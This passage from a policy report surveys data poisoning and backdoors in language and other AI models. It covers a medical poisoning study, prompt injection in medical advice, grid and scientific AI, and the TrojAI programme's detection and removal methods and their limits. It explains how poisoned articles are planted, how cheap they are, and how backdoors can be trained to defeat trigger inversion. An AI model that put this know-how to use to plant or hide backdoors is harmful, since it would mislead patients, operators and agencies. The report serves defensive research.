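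Using several suppliers is easier to arrange. GenAI.mil already offers ChatGPT and Grok alongside Google's Gemini (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). How much this helps depends on whether the models fail independently. If each of two models has an independent 2 per cent chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that both do is 0.04 per cent. If half of that risk instead comes from public web pages that poison both models together, the chance that both are poisoned rises to about 1 per cent, 25 times as high. Having several models also protects nobody unless employees compare their answers. If each person uses only one model, adding a second supplier makes it more likely that somebody is using a poisoned model, although fewer people will be using each model.

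Hershkovitz's Israeli memorandum starts from the problem that governments increasingly depend on data and models they don't control, especially in countries that buy much of their AI abroad. Hershkovitz advises agencies to assume that some poisoning will succeed, record where their data came from and plan for working with systems they can't fully trust. The memorandum gives these precautions more weight than a search for a perfect detector, but Hershkovitz still recommends research on detecting poison in very large datasets, tracing attackers and removing what a model has learned. Israel's National Cyber Directorate and the Defence Ministry's research arm support the project that produced the memorandum.

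Research on poisoning is easiest to justify where these precautions leave a large gap. The gap is widest for the analyst's tool, but the attack on it is also among the least proven. A poisoned coding assistant could affect more organisations at once, though ordinary code review would catch some of the damage. For many other systems, agencies have not yet shown that they use the precautions already available. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact AI systems that civilian agencies had deployed by 2025 lacked some of the risk-reduction information that the White House budget office requires.

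## Poisoned AI in hospitals, power grids and science

Civilian organisations also use AI for decisions that can injure people or cut off their electricity. The harm a poisoned model could do in these settings depends largely on whether anyone has time to check its output. A doctor can look up a suggested dose before prescribing it, but a model that controls when a power line disconnects may shut the line off before an engineer has read the first alarm.

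### False medical articles in a training set

Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University ran the best-known medical experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 as *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They used the Pile, a public dataset popular with developers of language models. In one test, as Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001 per cent, with 2,000 articles of false information about vaccines. A model trained on the altered text produced 4.8 per cent more harmful content.

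Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, describe that figure as a rise in harmful answers to adversarial prompts, so ordinary patients might see a smaller effect. They don't say whether it means 4.8 percentage points or 4.8 per cent of the original rate. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that more than 7 per cent of the poisoned model's answers contained wrong information. If harmful answers were about that common, a rise of 4.8 points would mean nearly one extra harmful answer in every 20, while a relative rise of 4.8 per cent would mean about one in 300.

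Standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning, according to NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital. A benchmark covers so much of medicine that wrong answers about one subject barely affect the score. If 10 questions in a 1,000-question exam concern vaccines and the poisoning makes the model get one more of them wrong, the score falls by a tenth of a percentage point. Because this attack had no trigger, a developer could have found the damage by asking hundreds of questions about vaccines, but it is hard to know which subject to test.

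TechSpot also reports the researchers' estimate that poisoning a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, would take 40,000 false articles, which an AI model could write for less than $100. The estimate assumes that the poison must stay at 0.001 per cent of the dataset as it grows. The 250-document experiment suggests that a constant number of documents might be enough, but there is so much accurate writing about vaccines that an attacker might well need more false articles to outweigh it in a larger dataset.

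The $100 covers writing the articles but not getting them into a dataset. NYU Langone describes hiding them in invisible code on web pages shortly before a crawler is due. If planted articles survived data cleaning only as often as the text in Graf and colleagues' simulation did, an attacker would have to plant them on about 30 million pages to get 40,000 into the dataset.

### Checking the answers

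Alber and colleagues also tested a defence that checks a model's answers without changing its training data. Software picks out the medical claims in an answer and flags any it can't match to a knowledge graph, a database of accepted medical relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The defence caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content, and 81.3 per cent of what it flagged was harmful. Artsi and colleagues give the F1 score, which combines the two rates, as 85.7 per cent. But the two rates work out to an F1 score of 86.3 per cent, so one of the three figures is slightly off.

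A smaller proportion of warnings would be correct in a hospital where harmful answers were rarer than in the test. If half of the test passages were harmful, the software wrongly flagged about 21 per cent of the harmless ones. At the same error rates, if 7 per cent of a hospital model's answers were harmful, about three-quarters of the warnings would be false alarms, and busy doctors might start to ignore the warnings. The software could also flag a correct finding too recent to be in the graph.

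A hospital could still justify the cost of such a tool even if nobody poisoned a medical model, because models make so many mistakes of their own. Artsi and colleagues describe a study of 100 summaries that GPT-4 wrote for patients leaving an emergency department. Only 33 were free of errors, and 42 contained invented information. Newer models probably do better, but a few errors from poisoning would be hard to notice among so many ordinary ones.

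A later paper, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, argues that when a medical tool retrieves documents or acts as an agent, instructions hidden in a web page or clinical note are often a more pressing danger than poisoning. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested such attacks on commercial models in 216 simulated conversations with patients. The attacks succeeded in 94.4 per cent of trials. The most dangerous scenarios included drugs such as thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects.

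The 94.4 and 4.8 per cent figures measure different things, so they don't show which danger is greater. Someone using prompt injection has to get their instructions into each conversation, directly or through a document the model reads. A single poisoned model could mislead patients at every hospital that used it.

Hospitals that download and adapt a model face a further risk, because someone may have tampered with it after its original training. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers inserted false medical facts by changing 1.1 per cent of a model's parameters. They tested the method on 1,025 false facts, and the model still performed well on other medical tasks. An attacker can also fine-tune a model on harmful advice, a method tested in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*.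 Filtering web data would not prevent either attack.

### Faults on the power grid

The US Department of Energy has selected a University of Arkansas project for a $750,000 award to protect AI on the electricity grid, according to the university's *DOE Funds U of A Research to Safeguard the AI* (2026). The award was not yet official when the university announced it in August. It is part of the Genesis Mission, a programme that President Trump created by executive order in 2025 to speed up research with AI. UW–Madison College of Engineering's *Ye is part of Genesis Mission to protect AI from cyber threats* reports 278 awards in the programme's first phase, including one for a similar project on AI that manages batteries.

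Power companies use AI to detect faults, classify events and make decisions in a fraction of a second. The Arkansas project deals with attackers who manipulate these systems so that a model misreads its data and triggers the wrong response. A small error in the equipment that protects the grid can grow into a widespread blackout.

Qinghua Li, who leads the project, will work with Brookhaven National Laboratory and Southern Methodist University on an automated toolkit that finds weaknesses in grid models and defends against attacks on them. Most earlier research tested one model at a time, but this toolkit will examine whole chains of connected models. Suppose one model estimates the current in a line, a second decides whether there is a fault and a third chooses the response. A manipulated sensor reading might change the first estimate only slightly, but enough for the second model to report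 a fault that doesn't exist. Someone who tested each model separately could miss this.

The university's announcement doesn't mention training data or poisoning, and the attacks it describes sound more like adversarial examples. The toolkit might still find some backdoors, since both kinds of attack depend on inputs that make a model fail. But if the toolkit searches by making small changes to normal readings, it could miss a trigger that looks nothing like those readings.

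An attacker who wanted to poison a grid model would probably have to reach its training data through a supplier or an insider. A model that reads voltages and currents is likely to learn from power companies' records and from simulations, so planting text on the web would not affect it. An attacker who did get access might need only a few false examples, because serious faults are rare and there would be few genuine examples to outweigh the false ones. The attacker would also have to make the trigger appear in the readings later, unless it occurs naturally, like the pattern of demand in a heatwave.

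The Department of Energy has also built a testbed for grid models, Mjölnir, which it introduced in April in *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). According to ExecutiveGov, users upload a model, and the testbed estimates how likely the model is to behave unsafely, reveal private data or perform worse under attack. Power companies can then compare models from different suppliers, which few could do reliably on their own. But like other tests of behaviour, Mjölnir could easily miss a backdoor.

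### Open models in the laboratory

Scientists in many fields download open models to analyse data. The National Science Foundation has given Indiana University $1.18 million to look for weaknesses in these models, according to iXBT.com (2026), a Russian technology news site. Sagar Samtani's team will first identify the open models that scientists use most and map their vulnerabilities. It will then build tools that help scientists judge the risks, choose safer models and generate patches. Finally, it will test the tools with Jetstream2, a cloud computing service the foundation provides for researchers.

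Samtani has relevant experience. A laboratory at the university's Kelley School of Business previously worked with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and the company Robust Intelligence on a database of risks in open-source models.

The Indiana project covers backdoors as well as other dangers, including leaks of patient data, theft of intellectual property and prompt injection. Samtani has expressed concern that a model might secretly send researchers' work to outsiders. Running the model on a computer with no internet connection would largely prevent this, but the model could still produce wrong results.

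VERITAS, another project the foundation supports, addresses the risk of wrong results. The University of Illinois School of Information Sciences (2026) warns that a manipulated model can produce false findings that look legitimate, and notes that scientific projects have rarely used red teams. VERITAS will employ an engineer to review selected AI projects and scan model files before scientists use them. It will also train students to detect poisoned data and inspect suspect models. The grants database OpenGrants lists a further $410,000 from the foundation for work at Purdue University on defending open models.

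Scanning and patching work better against malicious code in model files than against learned backdoors. Some model files can run code when a user opens them, and a scanner can search that code for malicious instructions, much as antivirus software does. A learned backdoor consists of ordinary-looking numbers spread through the model's parameters, so it contains no such instructions to find. Removing it may require further training, which the earlier experiments suggest often fails unless the developer knows what the backdoor does.

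Schneier (2026), in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, points to the risk from modified copies that volunteers share online. He quotes a warning from the security company ProjectDiscovery about "abliterated" models, which have been edited to stop refusing requests. Scientists might want one if the standard version refuses legitimate questions about viruses or poisons. Whoever edited the copy could also have added a backdoor with a trigger such as a customer's name or a future date. Comparing the copy's fingerprint with the original's would confirm that the two differ, which the user already knows, but wouldn't reveal what else the editor changed.

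Scientists have time to check a model's findings, but they usually check only the promising ones. In a hypothetical search for new drugs, a model examines 10,000 compounds and recommends 100, which a laboratory tests. A backdoor makes the model reject 10 compounds that would have worked. Testing the 100 recommendations would not reveal this. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10, the laboratory would have to test about 2,560 of the 9,900 rejected compounds, or roughly a quarter. Running the search again with an unrelated model and comparing the results would be far cheaper, although two models can disagree for many reasons other than a backdoor.

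### Advice and automatic action

A poisoned model that only gives advice can't do harm unless people follow the advice. It is unclear how often doctors would follow bad advice. Artsi and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, some with a language model's help. The model alone was about 90 per cent accurate, yet the doctors who used it did no better than the others, so they evidently did not simply copy its answers. But this doesn't show that they would reject bad advice, and Artsi and colleagues warn that good experiences with AI can lead people to trust it blindly.

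Researchers could measure this directly by planting known errors in a model's advice on written cases and counting how many the doctors catch. Such a trial would put no patients at risk. It could also test whether warnings from a knowledge graph help doctors catch the errors, and how many false alarms it takes before doctors stop reading the warnings.

When an AI system acts in a fraction of a second, a person has no time to intervene. A hypothetical American substation that must disconnect a faulty line within six cycles of the mains current, which runs at 60 cycles a second, has a tenth of a second to do it. Most people need about twice that long to press a button when a light comes on. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance how much the AI system can do alone. One option is to combine it with a conventional relay, which disconnects a line when the current passes a fixed limit.

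| Rule for disconnecting a line | Could a poisoned model cut off a healthy line? | Could it keep a faulty line connected? |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides alone | Yes | Yes |
| The model and a relay must agree | Only if the relay is also wrong | Yes |
| Either the model or a relay can disconnect it | Yes | Only if the relay is also wrong |
| Two of three devices must agree | Only if another device is also wrong | Only if another device is also wrong |

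Requiring two of three devices to agree gives the best protection, but a backdoor in one of them can still do harm. Suppose each device is normally wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority would then be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. If one device is a poisoned model and its trigger appears, that rises to about 2 per cent. Because these figures assume the devices fail independently, the other two should not be models trained on the same simulations.

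Nobody can review each decision a model makes on a power grid in time to stop it, so grid operators need research on safe limits, backup equipment and ways to test models for backdoors before installing them. They also need to know how quickly they can switch to conventional equipment if they distrust a model. Hospitals have less need for a perfect test, provided doctors actually check the model's advice.

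Open Campus' *UTA leads $750K project to reduce AI risks in scientific experiments* (2026) describes a project at the University of Texas at Arlington to develop safeguards for AI at particle accelerators and similar facilities. AI that adjusts such a machine while it is running needs safeguards more like those on the grid than those for a model that sorts data for a scientist to examine later. The Department of Energy has given the team nine months, until May 2027.

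## TrojAI: the US intelligence programme to find backdoors

Anyone who installs a finished model would benefit from a reliable test for backdoors. IARPA set out to develop one through a programme called Trojans in Artificial Intelligence, or TrojAI. According to the programme's web page, *TrojAI*, the agency briefed possible bidders on 26 February 2019, asked for proposals on 2 May and closed the call on 25 July. Research began in 2020. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to more types of model, and to removing backdoors as well as finding them. The last round of tests dates from December 2024, and Reese and colleagues completed the final report in January 2026.

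Four organisations led the research teams: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), the government contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International. They worked with universities including Purdue, Indiana, Boston and UC San Diego. NIST, Johns Hopkins APL, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories built and ran the tests.

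Neither IARPA's page nor the final report's chapters on the programme's history and lessons give a budget, but the cost of training the image classifiers can be estimated. Reese and colleagues write that each took 5 to 10 hours to train on a high-end chip. The test teams released or tested 6,790 of them, for a total of 34,000 to 68,000 hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, training them would have cost roughly $70,000 to $140,000. Paying staff at more than a dozen organisations for nearly five years must have cost far more.

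### Testing detectors on hidden models

IARPA designed the programme for a customer who receives a finished model and can't see its training data. The research teams therefore had to judge a model from its parameters and behaviour. Apart from some limited exploration, the programme did not cover finding poisoned items within a dataset, so TrojAI did little to improve the filters that developers use on web data.

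The work proceeded in rounds, each devoted to one type of model:

1. The test teams trained a batch of models for a task such as reading road signs, and put backdoors in about half of them.
2. They published some of the models, with labels showing which were poisoned, so that researchers could develop detectors.
3. Each research team packaged its detector as a self-contained program and sent it to NIST.
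4. NIST ran the program on models the team had never seen, using machines with no internet connection. For each model, the detector had to give a probability that it contained a backdoor.
5. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard, which outside researchers could also enter.

The test teams usually kept a third set of models in reserve. Researchers could submit a new detector about every 12 hours, so they might gradually have tuned their detectors to the hidden test. A much worse score on the reserve set would have revealed this.

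The test teams produced 19,264 models for the rounds. Of these, 6,882 performed older language tasks, such as judging whether a review was favourable, and 6,790 classified images. Another 2,568 did security work such as spotting malware, 1,912 controlled simulated agents and 918 located objects in pictures. Only 194, or 1 per cent, were large language models, although these took up a quarter of the storage space.

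The backdoors became more varied over time. In the first image rounds, the trigger was a coloured polygon stuck on a road sign. Later triggers worked only in one position or one colour, or changed the tint of the whole picture, as a photo filter does. A trigger could make an object detector miss one zebra in a herd while still finding the others. One simulated agent had learned to cross a grid while avoiding lava, but walked into it when five lava squares formed a cross.

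### Scoring a detector

At first, NIST ranked detectors with a measure that heavily penalised confident mistakes. Teams spent much time adjusting their probabilities to avoid the penalty, even when this did not change which models they flagged. NIST later switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks poisoned models relative to clean ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on average.

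Suppose a detector gives three poisoned models the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean models 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a poisoned model with a clean one. The poisoned model scores higher in eight of them, all except the pair with 0.4 and 0.6, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

A customer also needs a cut-off above which to reject a model. With a cut-off of 0.5, this detector would catch two of the three poisoned models and wrongly reject one clean model. At 0.35, it would catch all three but still reject the clean one.

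ROC-AUC also doesn't depend on how common backdoors are. If backdoors were rare, most alarms would be false, as with the warnings about medical answers. A detector might catch 90 per cent of poisoned models and wrongly flag 10 per cent of clean ones. In a TrojAI round, where about half the models were poisoned, nine in ten of its alarms would be correct. But if only one commercial model in 1,000 had a backdoor, scanning 10,000 models would produce nine correct alarms and 999 false ones. A customer could still use the detector to choose which models to examine more closely, but couldn't sensibly reject every model it flagged.

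### Weight analysis

The first of the programme's two main methods looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in a model's parameters, such as its weights. Researchers at UC San Diego developed a simple version for image classifiers with a backdoor that gives every picture containing the trigger the same label. The last layer of such a model has a row of weights for each label. To score a label, the model multiplies each feature it has found in the picture by the corresponding weight in that label's row and adds up the results.

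Most labels need high scores only for one kind of picture. The attacker's label has to win for pictures of every kind once the trigger is present, so its row tends to accumulate unusually large positive weights. The researchers add up each row and measure how far the largest total, $s_1$, stands apart from the second largest, $s_2$, compared with the full range down to the smallest, $s_{\min}$:

$$Q = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{s_1 - s_{\min}}$$

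In a hypothetical model with five labels, the totals are 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.3 and 5.9. The gap between the top two is 2.6 and the full range is 3.0, so $Q$ is 0.87, which points strongly to the fifth label. $Q$ also varies among clean models, so a large collection of clean and poisoned models helps researchers decide how high it must be to count as suspicious.

Many backdoors leave no such obvious trace, so ICSI's researchers let a computer learn what to look for:

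1. They collected models that they knew to be clean or poisoned.
2. For each layer of each model, they calculated statistics such as the largest weight, the average and the spread.
3. They trained an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart from these statistics.
4. They calculated the same statistics for a new model and ran the classifier on them.

This method is fast because it doesn't require running the suspect model on any inputs. Reese and colleagues give ICSI's times for seven rounds. In six of them, checking all the models took between 9 and 50 minutes. The seventh, an object-detection round, took 34 hours.

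A classifier that compares models' weights position by position can fail because the order of a model's internal units is arbitrary, so two models can behave identically with their weights in different places. Sorting the weights by size first can help. For one set of models that read handwritten digits, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But sorting also discards information about position, which is useful when all the models descend from the same original. In one such group of road-sign classifiers, sorting lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

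Weight analysis works less well on large models, where an attacker can spread a backdoor over so many parameters that each changes very little. It also needs a collection of similar models known to be clean or poisoned. The test teams could train hundreds of small classifiers, but no customer could train hundreds of copies of a leading commercial language model. When weight analysis does flag a model, it doesn't reveal the trigger, so the customer has little evidence to show a supplier who denies that anything is wrong.

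### Trigger inversion

The second method searches for the trigger itself. Neural Cleanse, which researchers outside the programme published in 2019, is an early version for image classifiers. It works roughly as follows:

1. Choose a label that the attacker might want, and collect some clean pictures of other things.
2. Add a patch to all the pictures, and measure how far the model's answers are from the chosen label.
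3. Adjust the patch slightly to bring the answers closer to that label, while keeping it as small as possible. Repeat this many times.
4. Do the same for every other label.
5. Flag the model if one label needs a much smaller patch than the others.

In symbols, for a chosen label $t$, the search looks for the mask $m$ and pattern $p$ that make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_i L\big(F_\Theta((1-m)\,x_i + m\,p),\; t\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

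Here $x_i$ is a clean picture, $F_\Theta$ is the model and $L$ is the penalty for an answer other than $t$. The mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much the pattern covers the original picture there. The total of those values, $|m|$, measures the size of the patch, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. Trigger inversion uses much the same procedure as training a model, but it changes the picture instead of the parameters $\Theta$.

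In a hypothetical classifier with ten labels, the smallest patch that turns any picture into a given label might be 200 to 260 pixels for nine of them. If 15 pixels are enough for the tenth, "speed limit", somebody has probably planted a backdoor. The customer can print the patch, stick it on a stop sign and see whether the model gets it wrong.

Searching for every label in turn is slow, so the teams looked for ways to abandon unpromising searches early. Purdue's K-Arm repeatedly switches to the label whose patch is small or shrinking quickly, which cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent. Object detectors are even harder to scan because a picture can contain many objects and the trigger may affect only one. Existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, but one round allowed only 10 minutes. Another Purdue program, ODSCAN, finished in a few hundred seconds by focusing on objects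 whose labels were already starting to change.

A search for triggers in text can't adjust a word gradually, as it can the colour of a pixel. PICCOLO, also from Purdue, avoids this problem by replacing the unknown trigger word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The search can adjust these probabilities gradually, and the words that end up with high values are possible triggers. PICCOLO then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. It reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models that performed older language tasks.

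Attackers can also prepare for trigger inversion. Indiana researchers in the programme developed a way to train backdoors that defeat this kind of step-by-step search without becoming less effective. They published the method to help improve detectors, but a scan that finds no trigger is now weaker evidence that a model is clean.

### Results by type of model

The table shows each method's best ROC-AUC in Reese and colleagues' main results. A dash means those results include no score.

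| Type of model and date of round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | – | 0.93 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Judging sentiment in text, March 2021 | – | 0.95 |
| Answering questions, September 2021 | – | 0.92 |
| Answering questions, August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
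| Simulated agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simulated agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

The trigger-inversion scores for simulated agents come from a related method. SRI's program measured how strongly each part of an agent's view affected its next move. Clean agents showed an aversion to nearby lava that poisoned agents lacked.

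Most of these scores are high, but they are the best of many attempts. In the February 2021 image round, for example, Indiana's trigger-inversion program scored only 0.61. A score can also depend heavily on the test. In the first of the two object-detection rounds, all the models came from two designs and one dataset, which made it easier for weight analysis to learn what a clean model looked like. The best weight-analysis score fell from 0.96 to 0.75 in the second round, which mixed several datasets and designs but still had less variety than commercial models.

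### Backdoors that work only some of the time

For most rounds, the test teams kept only models in which the backdoor worked reliably. A real attacker may not need a reliable backdoor. If thousands of programmers use a poisoned coding assistant, a backdoor that works one time in five will still put flaws into a lot of software.

The Software Engineering Institute tested whether weaker backdoors are harder to find, using models that NIST had rejected because their backdoors worked too poorly. In the August 2023 question-answering round, poisoned models had to score more than 0.75 on a measure of how well the backdoor worked, and most of the rejected ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4. When the researchers ran all the existing detectors on the rejected models, the median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

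The results for large language models were much worse. In the April 2024 round, every backdoor had to succeed more than 95 per cent of the time, and the best detectors from four teams had perfect scores. The researchers reran those four detectors on 12 models whose backdoors all fell short of that standard. Their scores varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. With so few models, the individual scores are imprecise. Even so, a detector that had seemed perfect depended on how reliably the backdoor worked, which a customer can't know in advance.

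### Natural trojans

Clean models can also behave as though they had a backdoor. If most cows in a model's training pictures stand on grass, the model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such accidental shortcuts "natural trojans", and they caused false alarms throughout the programme. Trigger inversion is especially prone to these false alarms because it looks for any small change that produces the wrong answer, whether or not an attacker planted the weakness.

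Some patches fool clean object detectors, which have no backdoor, more than half the time. When ODSCAN reconstructs the trigger of a real backdoor, the imperfect copy may work only 50 to 70 per cent of the time. The success rate alone therefore can't distinguish a backdoored detector from a clean one, so ODSCAN also uses the model's confidence in its wrong answer.

Purdue's Ex-Ray checks whether a suspected trigger relies on the same features that a model normally uses to tell two classes apart. Its developers give the example of a trigger that makes a face-recognition model mistake Alex for Brian, two men who differ only in their noses. If the trigger resembles Brian's nose, it is probably a natural weakness, but a yellow square unrelated to either face is more suspicious. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 25 per cent and another by 17 to 41 per cent.

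The test teams tried to reduce the problem by training their models to resist adversarial examples. Many commercial models won't have had such training, so the false-alarm rate outside the programme could be higher. Some of those alarms would still be useful, because an attacker who discovers a natural trojan can exploit it like a planted one, and a customer might want it fixed either way. But an intelligence agency that wants to know whether somebody has attacked its supplier needs to tell the two apart.

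### Detectors tuned to one round

NIST tested detectors from the second, third and fourth rounds, which all involved classifying images, on models from the other two rounds. The detectors often did badly outside their own round. A team that included Purdue and Rutgers did well in the third round, and some of its detectors from that round also worked on the second, but none worked well on the fourth. The team's later detectors worked better on the earlier rounds. SRI's fourth-round detectors did well on that round's models but not on those from the second or third.

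Some programs were also fitted too closely to the published examples and did worse on hidden models. NIST found no sign that teams had tuned their programs to the hidden test itself, because in the cases it examined, programs did not score much better on that test than on the reserve set.

Even a large collection of test models covers very little of what an attacker could do. For the February 2021 image round, NIST calculated that the settings its staff could vary, such as the number of labels and the type of trigger, allowed about 900 million models, but the analysis covered about 300. A detector's success on those 300 doesn't guarantee that it will work on an untested combination of settings.

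Moving a detection method from one type of model to another was harder still. The general ideas of weight analysis and trigger inversion carried over from images to language, but the teams had to do a lot of new work each time. Transfer within a type was sometimes much better. SRI's program for simulated agents scored 0.99 in one lava world and 0.98 in another without adjustment. An agency that buys many types of AI would therefore need several detectors and specialists to update them.

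### Removing a backdoor

A customer who finds a backdoor may not want to discard an expensive model. The teams tried three ways of making a backdoored model safe: changing its parameters, rejecting suspicious inputs, and altering inputs to disrupt any trigger. Blurring an image, for example, can remove a trigger that consists of a small, sharp-edged patch.

Peraton and Indiana's method, Selective Amnesia, changes the model's parameters. The researchers first train the model on clean examples with random labels, so that it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor. They then retrain it on a small set of clean, correctly labelled examples. The model relearns its normal task but not the backdoor, which is absent from these examples. The researchers don't need to know the trigger to use this method.

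NIST judged removal with a score it called fidelity. For a poisoned model,

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}$$

where $A$ is the backdoor's attack success rate and $C$ is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose a treatment reduces the attack success rate from 90 to 18 per cent and accuracy from 80 to 76 per cent. It has removed four-fifths of the backdoor's effect and preserved 95 per cent of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. For a clean model, only the second fraction counts.

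On image classifiers, the best method that Reese and colleagues describe scored either 0.94 or 0.97, as the final report gives both figures. SRI's program compared the model's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures, and corrected the new activity where necessary. The backdoors then worked only 7 per cent of the time.

Attempts to remove backdoors from language models went badly. In a late-2024 snapshot of the leaderboard, the leading entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the backdoors still worked 66 per cent of the time on average. The 0.52 overstates its success, because the published averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean. A program that did nothing would have scored 1 on each of those and 0 on the other 12, for an average of 0.43.

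Another entry reduced the attack success rate to about 41 per cent, but the treated models scored only 25 per cent on a general-knowledge test with four options per question, no better than guessing. Most of the other entries preserved the models' knowledge but left the backdoors largely intact.

A low attack success rate after treatment doesn't prove that a model is safe either. In the tests, NIST knew the trigger and could check whether it still worked, but a customer usually won't know it. The model may also contain a second backdoor that nobody has found. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing backdoors remains an unsolved problem and that defenders can't be certain a treated model is clean.

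### Large language models

The final report describes large language models as a "security crisis" and existing detection methods as obsolete for them. The details of the April 2024 round explain much of the apparent conflict between this assessment and the round's perfect scores.

The test included only 12 hidden models. If six had backdoors and a detector caught them all, it could still miss up to about 39 per cent of similar backdoors, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The backdoors were also easy to find, because each linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response and the models had memorised the phrases during training. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and when given the word "mercury", the poisoned model would supply the other two words.

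Purdue's winning program, BAIT, took advantage of the fixed responses. It tried each item in the vocabulary as the first word of the attacker's response and checked whether the model continued with unusual certainty, so it didn't need to look for the trigger. This method would find a planted slogan or a malicious web address, but it would be much less useful against a backdoor that makes a coding assistant write insecure code, because the code would be different each time.

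NIST later built subtler backdoors. In one, the trigger made a model answer the question correctly and then add an advertisement for an invented product. The model wrote a new advertisement to suit each question, so there was no fixed text to find. The summary tables for the two detection methods include no scores for the later language-model round, held in October 2024.

A trigger can also be a whole topic, such as computer science, as researchers at the Software Engineering Institute showed by editing a model's parameters. Searching for a particular word would not find this kind of trigger, since thousands of different sentences could set off the backdoor. Larger models are also harder to check. The largest in the programme had 9 billion parameters, and today's leading models are far larger.

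The institute found that backdoors leave traces inside language models. Its researchers recorded a model's internal activity and trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to recognise when a backdoor was active. The median ROC-AUC was 0.99. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, so the method is more useful for studying a known backdoor than for finding an unknown one. It also did worse, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.87, when the planted response could appear anywhere after the trigger instead of immediately.

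### What the money bought

TrojAI's clearest product is its collection of models. Detection researchers need examples to practise on, and companies have little reason to supply them to rivals. The hidden tests prevented developers from choosing the cases on which their detectors looked best, which a published collection can't do. Without those tests, researchers might never have discovered some of the failures described in this section.

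The programme also produced detection methods that work well on small models of a known type. These methods could already help an agency that buys an image classifier or a malware detector, if it has similar models for comparison and treats an alarm as a reason to investigate. They don't provide a general test for a commercial chatbot. Some of this research would have happened without IARPA, since BadNets and Neural Cleanse came from outside the programme. But outsiders had not built a comparable series of hidden tests across so many types of model.

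The programme's value in training researchers is harder to measure. The final report lists authors from at least seven universities, and the programme must have given many of them rare experience in the field. The number who still work on AI security would be a better measure of that training's value than the number of authors.

The evidence about limits is also valuable because it gives a government buyer good reason not to accept a single scan as proof that a language model is clean, and to spend money on records of where the model came from and on restricting what it can do. Reese and colleagues likewise recommend combining several defences. They leave audio models, larger language models and AI agents, among other areas, to later research.

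In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, Kristopher Reese, who managed the programme for IARPA, said that the teams had produced a little more than 150 publications. That number measures output and is little evidence of whether anyone is safer. Reese also said that TrojAI's data seemed to have become a standard for research on such attacks. He gave the example of a presentation by the Alan Turing Institute, which had no part in the programme but, he said, used its data to develop a kind of firewall for AI agents.

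In the final report, Reese and colleagues admit that they had hoped to involve the wider research community more than they did. In their section on commercial and governmental impact, they discuss the damage backdoors could do but name no company or agency that uses TrojAI's tools to check models before buying or installing them.

In one reported use outside the test rounds, researchers ran TrojAI detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is some of the only direct evidence on how common backdoors are. But their account doesn't give the number of models scanned, and the detectors' weaknesses make a negative result hard to interpret.

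Reese told SIGNAL Media that he hoped some organisation would test AI models before agencies buy them, much as Underwriters Laboratories tests electrical goods. He also hoped for a commercial or government "anti-virus" for models already in use. To show that the programme led to either, IARPA would need to report how many models agencies had scanned, how many alarms were real and whether any agency had rejected a model as a result.

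## DARPA's programmes: GARD and AI Forge

TrojAI was meant to help customers inspect finished models. In early 2019, while IARPA was still preparing TrojAI, the US military's research agency, DARPA, announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme to make models harder to deceive in the first place. In June 2026 DARPA launched AI Forge, which funds research very differently.

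| | GARD | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Planned length | 48 months, in three phases | Up to 12 months for each project |
| Money | "Multimillion-dollar" for one team | $750,000 to $3 million or more for each project |
| Who can lead a team | Companies and universities | American universities and military academies |
| Research agenda | Set in 2019, with newly published attacks added | Revised every six months |
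| Role of AI companies | Some did the research | They advise, help set the agenda and supply computing |

### What GARD set out to do

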